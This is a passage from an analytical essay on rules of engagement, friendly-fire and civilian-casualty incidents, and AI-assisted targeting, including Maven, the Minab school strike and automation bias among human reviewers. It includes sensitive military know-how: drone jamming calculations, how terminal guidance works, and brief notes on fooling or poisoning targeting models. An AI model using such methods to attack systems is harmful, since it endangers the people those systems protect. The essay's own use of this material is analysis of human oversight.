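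Such limits don't remove the risk to friendly forces. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett*, set to an automatic mode, fired at chaff from the battleship *Missouri* and hit the battleship. *Hanit* was operating among Israeli jets, some of which might have flown low and fast enough to meet the conditions above. The navy would have had to keep Israeli pilots out of that part of the sky or accept some danger to them. Either choice has a drawback, but a commander can make it before the battle, with time to consult the air force.

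The captain's control then depends on his being able to predict what the weapon will do and knowing how it is set. On *Vincennes*, the one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, so it was ready but needed one more human action before it could shoot. *Stark*'s captain believed his ship was at a higher state of readiness than the officers on watch did. *Hanit*'s captain did not know that his main missile defence was off. The captains of *Stark* and *Hanit* needed accurate reports on their own ships more than they needed extra time to approve a shot.

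## Rules that require certainty about the target

A captain who limits automatic fire still has to decide how sure his crew must be before they shoot at anything else. Commanders settle this in rules of engagement, which are orders on whom troops may attack, where, with which weapons and on what evidence. Some rules let troops fire on anyone they recognise as part of an enemy force, while others let them fire only at someone who is attacking or about to attack.

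Evidence of a target's identity usually improves as the target gets closer, so demanding more certainty shortens the range at which a force can fire. A missile is useful only out to the distance at which it can hit a target or the distance at which the crew can identify one, whichever is shorter. A crew that moves closer to identify a target may also lose surprise, and some targets will be gone before anyone is sure.

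### Visual identification over Vietnam

American fighter crews over North Vietnam usually had to see an aircraft and recognise it before firing. Their F-4 Phantoms carried the AIM-7 Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that could hit an oncoming aircraft ten miles away in good conditions. However, a pilot might not recognise a MiG-21, a small Soviet-built fighter, until it was two miles away.

Two jets flying towards each other at 500 knots each close one nautical mile every 3.6 seconds. A crew that can fire at ten miles has 36 seconds before the aircraft pass, while one that has to wait until two miles has about seven. A Sparrow of that period needed several of those seconds to launch and begin steering, so the rule eliminated most head-on shots. Crews had to turn in behind the MiG instead, and the MiG could usually turn more tightly.

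Commanders imposed the rule because most of the aircraft in the area were American. Suppose a radar shows 95 American aircraft and five MiGs, and one in ten American transponders fails to answer an IFF query. On average, 9.5 American aircraft and all five MiGs would not answer, so an aircraft that doesn't answer has only a 34 percent chance of being hostile. Crews who fired at every aircraft that didn't answer would hit almost twice as many Americans as enemies.

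### A missile that mostly missed

CSBA's *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield* reports that 27 of 340 Sparrow launches from 1965 to 1968 were hits, or 8 percent. The Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile, hit with 29 of 187, or 16 percent. The visual rule did little to limit the Sidewinder, since pilots could usually see anything within its range, so something besides the rule was clearly causing misses.

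In 1968 the Navy told Captain Frank Ault to find out what was going wrong. Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969) describes how his team had hoped to find a few major faults but found a "virtual jungle of problems", more than 200 in all. Designers had built the Phantom's missile computer for shots at high-flying bombers that did not manoeuvre, but crews were fighting small, turning MiGs at low altitude. A guidance unit sent back to the United States for repair was out of use for about nine months. Fighter squadrons also flew bombing missions, which left them less time to train for air combat.

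Ault's team split a Sparrow shot into stages and estimated how often each succeeded. The 37 percent in the first row is the product of their estimates for the radar and the missile.

| Stage | New missiles in tests | Practice shots by the fleet | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and missile both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Missile launches and its motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew make no error | 99% | 96% | 68% |
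| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Whole shot succeeds | 57% | 23% | 13% |

These figures can be used to roughly separate the effect of the rule from that of the missile. The rule would mainly have affected the crew's stage, because it forced pilots into turning fights in which they often fired from outside the missile's limits. If the rule had caused every crew error, removing it would have raised the success rate in combat from 13 to 19 percent. If crews had made the same errors but the equipment had worked as well as in the tests of new missiles, the rate would have been 39 percent. The radar, missile and fuze worked about as often in combat as in practice, where crews had no enemy to identify, so the rule probably did little harm at those stages.

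The hit rate leaves out the shots that crews never took. If the rule blocked 100 correctly aimed long-range shots, it saved about 19 MiGs, given how the equipment performed in combat. It would have saved 57 if the equipment had performed as it did in the tests. The rule therefore prevented relatively few kills at the time, partly because the missile was so bad, and it would prevent more as the missile improved.

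Ault wanted the Navy to freeze the missiles' designs and make them more reliable, even if it had to give up some performance improvements. He also wanted better training for aircrews. War on the Rocks traces the Navy Fighter Weapons School, known as TOPGUN, to his review, and puts the earlier American kill ratio at two enemy aircraft for each American one. In 1972 the Navy's ratio rose to about twelve to one by the usual count, while the Air Force, which had no comparable school, stayed near two to one.

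The Navy lost so few fighters to MiGs in 1972 that one or two more losses would have changed its kill ratio a lot, and by then its crews also had better radar warning from ships. But they won nearly all of those fights with Sidewinders at close range, so retraining seems to have helped them greatly without any change to the visual rule. The Sparrow remained poor, with a hit rate of 11 percent in 1972 and 1973 according to CSBA. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Flashback air to air missile reliability problems during the air war* notes that modest wartime changes in missile design made little difference.

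### Identifying aircraft from further away

Late in the war the Air Force fitted some Phantoms with a device called Combat Tree, which picked up signals from the MiGs' own IFF transponders. Ordinary IFF can only confirm a friend, and no reply may mean an enemy or a broken radio, whereas Combat Tree gave positive evidence of an enemy. Suppose that, in the example above, the device detects 60 percent of MiGs and wrongly flags one American aircraft in 1,000. It would then flag three MiGs and about 0.1 Americans, so 97 percent of the aircraft it flagged would be hostile.

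Commanders could then let crews with the device fire before seeing the target. On 10 May 1972, a flight of Phantoms led by Major Robert Lodge used it to identify approaching MiG-21s and shot down three. Another group of MiGs, which the device had missed, then shot down Lodge.

By the 1991 Gulf War, American F-15s could recognise some types of aircraft by how their engine blades reflected radar, and radar planes tracked most friendly flights. The rules let pilots fire beyond visual range if they had enough independent evidence of the target's identity. About 16 of the coalition's roughly 40 air-to-air victories involved such shots, and coalition fighters shot down no friendly aircraft. The Sparrow's hit rate had risen to 51 percent, according to CSBA.

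Better identification explains only part of the success, because the missile had also improved and many Iraqi pilots were trying to escape. But the Gulf War shows that a force can loosen a rule without shooting down its own aircraft if it first gets better at telling friend from foe. Pilots still needed evidence of a target's identity, and those without the equipment to get it themselves had to wait for someone else to provide it.

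### When people identify the wrong target

Observers can misidentify a target even at close range. On 14 April 1994 two American F-15s intercepted two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where a coalition was enforcing a no-fly zone. The pilots queried the helicopters by IFF (identification friend or foe) but got no reliable answer, partly because the helicopters were using the wrong code for that area. The lead pilot flew past in clear weather and reported two Hinds, Soviet-designed helicopters that Iraq flew. His wingman also flew past but did not positively identify them, and the lead pilot took the wingman's radio call as confirmation. The F-15s shot down both helicopters, killing all 26 people aboard.

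The pilots had no need to hurry, because even real Hinds would have posed little threat to them. When the threat is that low, the firing rule in the opening section sets the threshold for firing close to certainty. The pilots had identified the helicopters by eye, as the rules required. They also expected to be the first coalition aircraft in the zone that day, and controllers in a radar plane who had been tracking the Black Hawks did not correct them.

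The crew of USS *Gettysburg* made a similar assumption early on 22 December 2024. The cruiser was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea from the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group that had been firing drones and missiles at the ships. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation. The crew mistook an F/A-18 coming in to land for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down. They then fired at a second F/A-18, and that missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

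Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that people aboard *Gettysburg* thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The network that shares positions between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had also been failing, as IFF did in Iraq in 2003, but the sailors on watch did not know it was out of order. A radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar, and the cruiser had reduced its own radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer responsible gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

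Investigators judged the captain's decision wrong given the information he had and, in wording quoted by Task & Purpose, "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. It also found the IFF software fault on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis. A captain facing a real cruise missile can't wait for a visual identification, so a stricter rule would have been hard to follow. Working IFF would have protected the pilots without slowing the ship's defence.

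In both cases the crews believed that no friendly aircraft were nearby. That belief can outweigh what they see. Suppose a pilot thinks the odds are 999 to 1 that a helicopter is hostile, then sees features that are ten times as likely on a friendly helicopter as on an enemy one. He should still put the odds at about 100 to 1 that it is hostile. So a rule that requires a last look does little good if the list of friendly aircraft is wrong.

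### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during Iranian attacks. All six crew members survived. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* summarises later press reports, which attribute all three losses to one Kuwaiti fighter pilot who fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country. A drone had killed six Americans at a base in Kuwait the day before, according to EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*.

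Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) calls the pilot's failure to identify the jets the most important missing piece. An unverified video suggests he was close enough to see at least one of them. Some commentators have wondered whether he fired deliberately. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the losses as friendly fire and gives no cause. If the press reports are right, a human pilot decided to fire each time, possibly with a clear view. The three shots may all have followed from one mistaken belief, so they shouldn't count as three independent failures.

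In another friendly-fire incident on 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that, according to a preliminary assessment, the cause was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft after a series of Iranian drone and missile threats. The pilot survived, and the investigation continues. Iran's armed forces said the other aircraft was also an F-16, which the US military has not confirmed.

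By October, the Congressional Research Service had listed five crewed American fighters and attack jets as destroyed, three of them by friendly fire. Adding the F-16 brings the friendly-fire losses to four out of six. As in the 1991 Gulf War, the share is high partly because the enemy shot down so few. But friendly fire can be among the main threats to the pilots of a force that is winning in the air, and in that case better identification would save more aircraft than faster shooting.

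### Tighter rules in Afghanistan

Misidentification also caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw four figures who seemed to be digging on a ridge, one with what looked like a slung weapon. They were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the soldiers' attack killed one and wounded others.

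Watching a target for longer did not always prevent civilian casualties. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. During that time the vehicles changed direction, stopped for prayers and moved to about 12 kilometres from American troops. Analysts watching the video reported that children were present, but the drone crew did not tell the troops on the ground. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties.

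By American estimates, at least 26 civilians died in an incident at Bala Balouk, Afghanistan, in May 2009. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of the international force there soon afterwards, restricted air strikes and artillery fire on homes. His staff also had planners place snipers in advance so that troops would need bombs less, and had units study an area's normal daily life so that they would not mistake it for enemy activity.

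The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. These deaths fell while the international force was growing quickly. CNA calls the changes a "win-win" because they reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to missions and no increase in the force's own casualties, and in some settings missions went better.

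CNA bases this finding on earlier military studies and gives no figures, so it is hard to check. Deaths in the international force rose from about 520 in 2009 to about 710 in 2010. But troop numbers rose by more than half, and many of the new troops went to the most violent districts, so the totals can't show whether the rules led to more deaths among the troops, only that any such increase was too small to stand out.

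The wording of the rules was probably not the main reason for the improvement. Commanders had issued restrictions in 2005, 2007 and 2008, but CNA found that these failed to prevent the worst incidents. It credits the later progress largely to planning that left troops with fewer decisions to make on the spot, which is a different kind of restraint from asking a soldier under fire to be more certain.

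### Whether civilian deaths lead to more attacks

McChrystal argued that killing civilians created new enemies. In 2010 Luke Condra, Joseph Felter and colleagues tested this by comparing Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence, using the force's own records of civilian casualties and attacks. A typical incident, in which international forces killed or wounded two civilians, led to about six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. They did not find the same lasting effect in Iraq.

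An effect of that size would change the decision to fire even for a commander who cared only about his own troops. Suppose a strike on real insurgents prevents four attacks and a strike on civilians causes six. In the firing rule, *F* is then 6 and *M* is 4, so the commander should hold fire unless he is more than 60 percent sure that the targets are insurgents.

Other research makes the effect less certain. The political scientist Jason Lyall studied nearly 23,000 air operations in Afghanistan between 2006 and 2011, including both air strikes and low passes meant to frighten insurgents. He found that insurgent attacks rose for at least 90 days after air strikes, but civilian casualties explained little of the increase. Insurgents seemed to be attacking to protect their reputation for resolve. If he is right, identifying targets more carefully would save civilians but do little to reduce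 attacks, while fewer strikes might do both.

In Lyall's earlier study of Chechnya, by contrast, villages that Russian artillery had shelled had 24 percent fewer insurgent attacks afterwards than similar villages that had not been shelled. The laws of war forbid indiscriminate shelling, so a force that obeys them could not adopt this tactic, but the finding means that harming civilians doesn't always strengthen an insurgency. The military case for tighter rules is therefore weaker than the humanitarian one, though it may well have been right for Afghanistan.

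### Objections from troops and commanders

Many soldiers in Afghanistan said that the rules left them without support when they needed it. Their best-known example is the battle of Ganjgal on 8 September 2009. Insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers, who repeatedly called for artillery and air support. The command post refused or delayed many of the requests. Four Americans and several Afghans were killed, and a fifth American later died of his wounds. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the command post. McChrystal's directive did not forbid fire in self-defence.

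That finding only partly answers the soldiers' objections, because averages like CNA's could easily hide a few battles in which people died because of extra caution. Officers who expect punishment for civilian deaths may apply a rule more strictly than its author intended. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in 2010, kept the emphasis on protecting civilians but barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval, evidently because he thought some had gone too far.

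Hart, a US Air Force major, had already argued in *Fratricide* (2004) that friendly fire incidents lead commanders to slow operations, supervise too closely and write overly complex rules, until troops hesitate long enough for the enemy to kill them first. His example is from December 2001, when American special forces accidentally called in a satellite-guided bomb from a B-52 on their own position. The military temporarily halted B-52 sorties of that kind, although they had been very effective.

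Hart's argument supports critics of strict rules, but it also supports preventing the mistakes that lead to those rules. The Air Force's treatment of Patriot in 2003 is another example of mistakes leading to strict rules.

### Wars between large armies

Some of the Afghan evidence does not apply to a war against another state's army. A state can conscript soldiers regardless of how its people feel about a particular air strike, so the revenge that Condra and colleagues measured would matter less. Letting a target escape would usually be more dangerous, because a rocket battery can fire again within minutes at a whole battalion, while an insurgent with a rifle can ambush a patrol. Both differences are reasons to require less certainty before firing, although a force that kills civilians could still lose allies or support at home.

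Identifying the enemy can also be easier. CNA notes that in 2003 Iraq's regular forces mostly wore uniforms, used military equipment and stayed away from civilian areas, though irregular fighters did not. But when both sides have armoured vehicles and aircraft, troops are more likely to mistake friends for enemies. CNA attributes 19 of the 109 American casualties (17 percent) in the main fighting in Iraq that year to friendly fire.

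Two of CNA's examples again involved a false report that no friendly forces were nearby. At Nasiriyah, controllers told American A-10 pilots that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. The pilots attacked at least eight times and killed at least ten Marines. Near Basra, two A-10 pilots saw orange on some vehicles and wondered whether it was a friendly marking. They asked their controller, who wrongly said that no friendly forces were close. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier.

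Better tracking of friendly units would help more here than a stricter rule. American ground units in Iraq had several tracking systems that could not exchange data with each other or with aircraft. Hart reports that users praised Blue Force Tracker, the most successful of these, but that its position updates could arrive up to five minutes late. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels 2.5 kilometres in that time. The Army had abandoned an earlier identification device in 2001 because it cost up to $40,000 per vehicle and did not work with aircraft.

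Watching a target patiently before striking helped in Afghanistan, but it would be much harder against a state that can shoot down drones. Afghan insurgents could rarely threaten a drone circling for hours over a village. In operations against Iran, the United States had lost at least 45 MQ-9 Reaper drones by August 2026, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. A commander who required hours of watching before each strike would have to accept more drone losses or leave many targets alone.

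## Human control of drones and AI targeting

A drone that can circle a village for hours gives its crew time to be careful, but only while they can communicate with it. Most small attack drones rely on a radio link to send video to the pilot and receive steering commands. If the enemy jams the link, the pilot loses control even when the rules require a human to have it. ARI calls this the strongest operational case for taking people out of the loop, because a drone that cannot act alone is useless once its link is jammed.

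### When jamming cuts the link

A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose a pilot sits 10 kilometres from the target and the enemy keeps a jammer of equal power beside it. When the drone is *d* kilometres from the target, the jammer's signal at the drone is stronger than the pilot's by a factor of

((10 − *d*) / *d*)².

Halfway to the target, the two signals are equally strong. One kilometre from the target, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the other. A good radio can work through much of this interference, for example by hopping between frequencies. If the drone's radio can tolerate a jamming signal 100 times as strong, the link fails about 900 metres from the target, when the drone still has 36 seconds to fly at 25 metres a second.

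Without steering, a drone will nearly always miss its target. A heading error of one degree puts it 16 metres off course after 900 metres, and a truck at 30 kilometres an hour moves 300 metres in 36 seconds.

Terminal guidance is software that flies this last stretch. While the link still works, the pilot marks the target in the video and confirms the choice. The drone's computer stores what that patch looks like, finds the closest match in each new frame, and steers towards it. The simplest software doesn't have to identify the object as a tank. It can lose the target behind smoke or trees, or jump to something similar nearby. It also can't help if the link fails before the camera shows the target clearly. A radio that tolerated a factor of only 10 would lose contact 2.4 kilometres out, where a cheap camera might not show a target clearly enough to mark.

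Guidance raises the hit rate more when the enemy jams more heavily. Let *h* be the chance of a hit when the link holds, *j* the share of flights on which jamming cuts the link, and *g* the chance that a guided drone hits after a cut. If we ignore lucky hits after a cut, unguided drones hit on (1 − *j*)*h* of their flights, and guidance adds *jg*. The table uses invented values of 70 percent for *h* and 50 percent for *g*.

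| Flights on which jamming cuts the link | Hits without guidance | Hits with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 68% |
| 40% | 42% | 62% |
| 80% | 14% | 54% |

The same software adds 5 percentage points to the hit rate in the first row and 40 in the last, so a hit rate from one part of the front may be a poor guide to the rate in another. The reported rate also depends on who compiles it. A manufacturer might leave out drones that never reached the target area, and a unit might give its guided drones to its best pilots. A fair comparison would have the same crews fly both types against similar targets and count every launch.

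Drones can sometimes withstand jamming without being autonomous. Both armies in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands without radio. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the spool adds weight, and the fibre limits the range and can snag.

### What the pilot still decides

With terminal guidance, a person still decides whether to launch, where to search, what to attack and when to lock on, but the pilot can no longer call off the attack in the last seconds. Forces already accept this with artillery, since nobody can recall a shell. ARI cites Scharre's argument that people can keep control without steering a weapon, as long as they "remain in charge of authorizing targets for engagement".

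The remaining danger is that the software switches to the wrong object. If it does so on one in 20 jammed flights, then in the middle row of the table it causes two wrong attacks and 20 extra hits per 100 launches. That is worth accepting unless a wrong attack does more than ten times as much harm as a hit does good. The wrong object is probably a wreck or a bush if the drone is flying between two lines of trenches, but it could be a bus in a town. A commander could therefore allow the feature between the trenches and forbid it in towns.

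Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that the Russian Lancet drone, widely used in Ukraine, reportedly includes AI-based autonomous targeting. They add that such a weapon may switch between attacking targets a person has authorised and attacking targets its software selects.

If a drone loses its link and then searches for a target by itself, software chooses the target, whereas under terminal guidance the pilot does. The search can last many minutes and cover ground that nobody has checked. Jamming is therefore a strong argument for letting software finish an attack that a person has chosen, but a weaker one for letting software choose the target. Each drone carries only one warhead, which limits the damage from a single mistake, but a thousand drones running the same software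 can all make the same mistake.

### How Maven proposes targets

Other military AI works far from the front, helping staff decide what to strike. The best-known American system is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the current version, built by Palantir, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can rank targets, suggest which unit should strike each one and with what weapon, and propose a route. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Since late 2024 it has also used Claude, Anthropic's language model. An officer selects a target and a strike plan by clicking on a screen.

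American officials have confirmed that AI tools played a large part in the war with Iran. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Accounts differ on what the AI contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. None of these accounts separates the targets that AI found from those it only ranked or displayed.

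The Pentagon defends Maven by arguing that striking so quickly kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. That is plausible, but the number of targets is a better measure of activity than of effectiveness. The list can grow because the software finds more enemy targets or because staff accept weaker evidence.

Faster targeting also moves the bottleneck from finding targets to checking them. If one analyst needs 15 minutes to check a target, checking 340 targets a day takes 85 hours of work, or about 11 analysts on eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for a force that can strike that many targets, but the force still needs to have those analysts available.

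Hegseth's department was cutting civilian protection staff. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the department ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs the war, shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) adds that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. These teams did not necessarily vet every target, so the cuts don't show that any particular strike went unchecked.

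### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Klare gives more than 170. Most of the dead were children. The school had its own website, though its building had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times.

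Old data is the best-supported explanation. A Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised by The Decoder, found that an analyst had noticed the change of use in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the official target database, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years late. The Pentagon therefore had the information it needed, but the people choosing targets did not see it.

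Human review failed too, as staff looked at the building several times without correcting the entry. The Office of Senator Kaine complained in a letter that they kept revalidating it as a military target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that reviewers also check targets in the last day or two before an attack, but would have had little reason to doubt this one unless they compared old images with new. It is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional process that tests the underlying intelligence. Repeated approvals add little confidence if each relies on the same outdated record, just as agreement between two Patriot radars meant little when interference affected both.

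There is some evidence that haste contributed. Common Dreams relays a CNN report in which three anonymous sources said that senior officers were warned that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date, but bypassed the warnings for "expediency". If this is right, it counts directly against the claim that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

The role of AI is still unresolved. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts. These accounts can all be true. Maven could have recommended the building because the database classed it as military, in which case the software passed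 on a human error. It could also have done harm indirectly, by speeding up targeting so much that reviewers had too little time.

A different mistake is also possible. One person told the Washington Post (2026) that an arms depot in the same area was a target, but did not know whether the missile hit the school by accident or officials mistook the school for the depot.

The official findings might settle some of this, but the Pentagon has not released them. Lawmakers say an outside general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has kept it since, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission saw grounds to believe that the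 strike was a war crime. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines the available evidence on whether it broke the laws of war.

#### What a check would have cost

The school was a fixed building, and an analyst had identified the problem seven years before the attack, so a check did not have to delay anything. Spending 15 minutes on each of 13,000 targets would take 3,250 hours, or about four weeks for 20 analysts, and they could do much of that work before a war. If one entry in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building, the full list contains 13 such entries, and a check that catches nine in ten leaves about one. The premise that restraint loses a force time or shots looks false for fixed targets. It is more plausible for a mobile missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes.

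AI could do part of the checking. Albergotti argues that it would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can compare satellite images and search public records much faster than people can. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That should help if the software consults sources other than the target database, because the old entry alone would not reveal the mistake.

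### Whether reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

Pentagon strategy documents keep responsibility for decisions with military leaders and authorised personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. This protects people from a machine's errors only if the person responsible notices them. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that putting someone in front of a machine can create "a false sense of security" because of automation bias.

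Kahn also gives an example in which human control makes things worse. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But that task is narrow and the physics barely changes between launches, whereas recognising targets in a new country is much less predictable.

Time pressure weakens a reviewer's judgement. ARI cites work by the engineer Mary Cummings, who found that people with less time are more likely to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. It also cites a laboratory study of automated driving by Zhenji Lu and colleagues, who measured how long people needed to understand a traffic scene. In ARI's summary, people who see a situation for less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of it, and their understanding improves noticeably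 with up to about seven seconds of viewing.

A targeting officer would probably do worse than those figures. A driver can see the other cars, but a reviewer sees only what the software displays, which may leave out the decisive fact. Nobody looking at an old image of the Minab compound for seven seconds could have learned that the building had become a school.

Reviewers also get little practice at rejecting bad recommendations if the software is usually right. Someone who reviews 50 targets a day from a system that errs once in 1,000 will see an error about once every 20 working days. Some airports deal with a similar problem in X-ray screening by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real bags. An armed force could insert known false targets during exercises. If reviewers caught 45 out of 50, their approval would be a real safeguard, at least against that type of error, but if they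 caught only five, the approval step would mostly add delay.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the Minab school strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

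### Why learned models fail in new places

Patriot and Aegis follow rules that engineers wrote, whereas a modern image-recognition model gets its rules from training. Developers show the model thousands of labelled pictures, and the training process adjusts millions of its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, so engineers can't simply look up the rule it uses to recognise a tank.

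Such a model can be confident and wrong because of how it computes confidence. A common design gives each category *i* a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores into percentages:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The percentages always add up to 100 across the categories the model was trained on. Suppose a model trained only on tanks and trucks processes an image of a combine harvester. If the harvester scores three points higher as a tank, the model labels it a tank with 95 percent confidence. That figure means only that, by the model's scoring, the harvester fits "tank" better than "truck". Developers can add an "unknown" category, but they then need examples of the objects that might turn up.

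Maven's image recognition was trained mainly on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the United States tried to use it to monitor refugee movements after Russia invaded Ukraine, it performed so poorly that the developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data, ARI reports. Testing can miss such a weakness. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a model trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe may still do badly in the tropics. Repeatedly adjusting the model to improve its European scores can make this worse.

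An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Researchers have made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting tape on it. An army that learned how a targeting model works could try to disguise its vehicles in a similar way, or tamper with the model's training data.

AI targeting differs from older weapons in degree. Patriot's fixed software also failed, in the Tornado shootdown and at Dhahran. But engineers could trace the Dhahran clock error to a single line of arithmetic and correct it everywhere. Retraining a model on new pictures may fix one mistake without revealing which others remain.

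The Ukrainian episode gives some support to fielding systems early and fixing them in use. The fault appeared quickly, and Maven's developers knew how to respond. But Maven was being used to watch refugees, so its mistakes wasted time and did not kill anyone. A weapon that fired on what it recognised would have revealed the same fault by attacking the wrong targets.

### What US policy requires

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is still the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets on its own once switched on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks specific targets a person has selected, so a drone with terminal guidance would normally count as semi-autonomous. The directive requires both kinds to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

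That phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. Kahn writes that the US government chose it to cover all kinds of systems, and that people remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. For a close-in gun defending a ship, the appropriate judgement may be the captain's decision to switch it on. The directive therefore restricts autonomy less than its critics and supporters sometimes suggest. It is also departmental policy, so a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. Because it does not cover targeting software, it would have had little effect on how Maven handled the site in Minab.

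### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was about who sets the limits on a model's use. The company would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Amodei's reason for the weapons limit was that today's models are too unreliable. The department's January strategy takes the opposite position, calling for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. On that view, the law and the chain of command already limit what troops may do, and a supplier should not be able to add restrictions.

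The department's argument is strong even if Amodei is right about reliability. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that the company behind it will not object halfway through an operation. But this argument is about who has authority over the tool's use, and it doesn't show that Claude could safely run an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon could insist on deciding for itself and still decide not to use Claude that way.

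The Pentagon barred Anthropic from military work, labelled it a supply-chain risk, and brought in OpenAI and other companies to replace it. Anthropic sued in March. On 13 October it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

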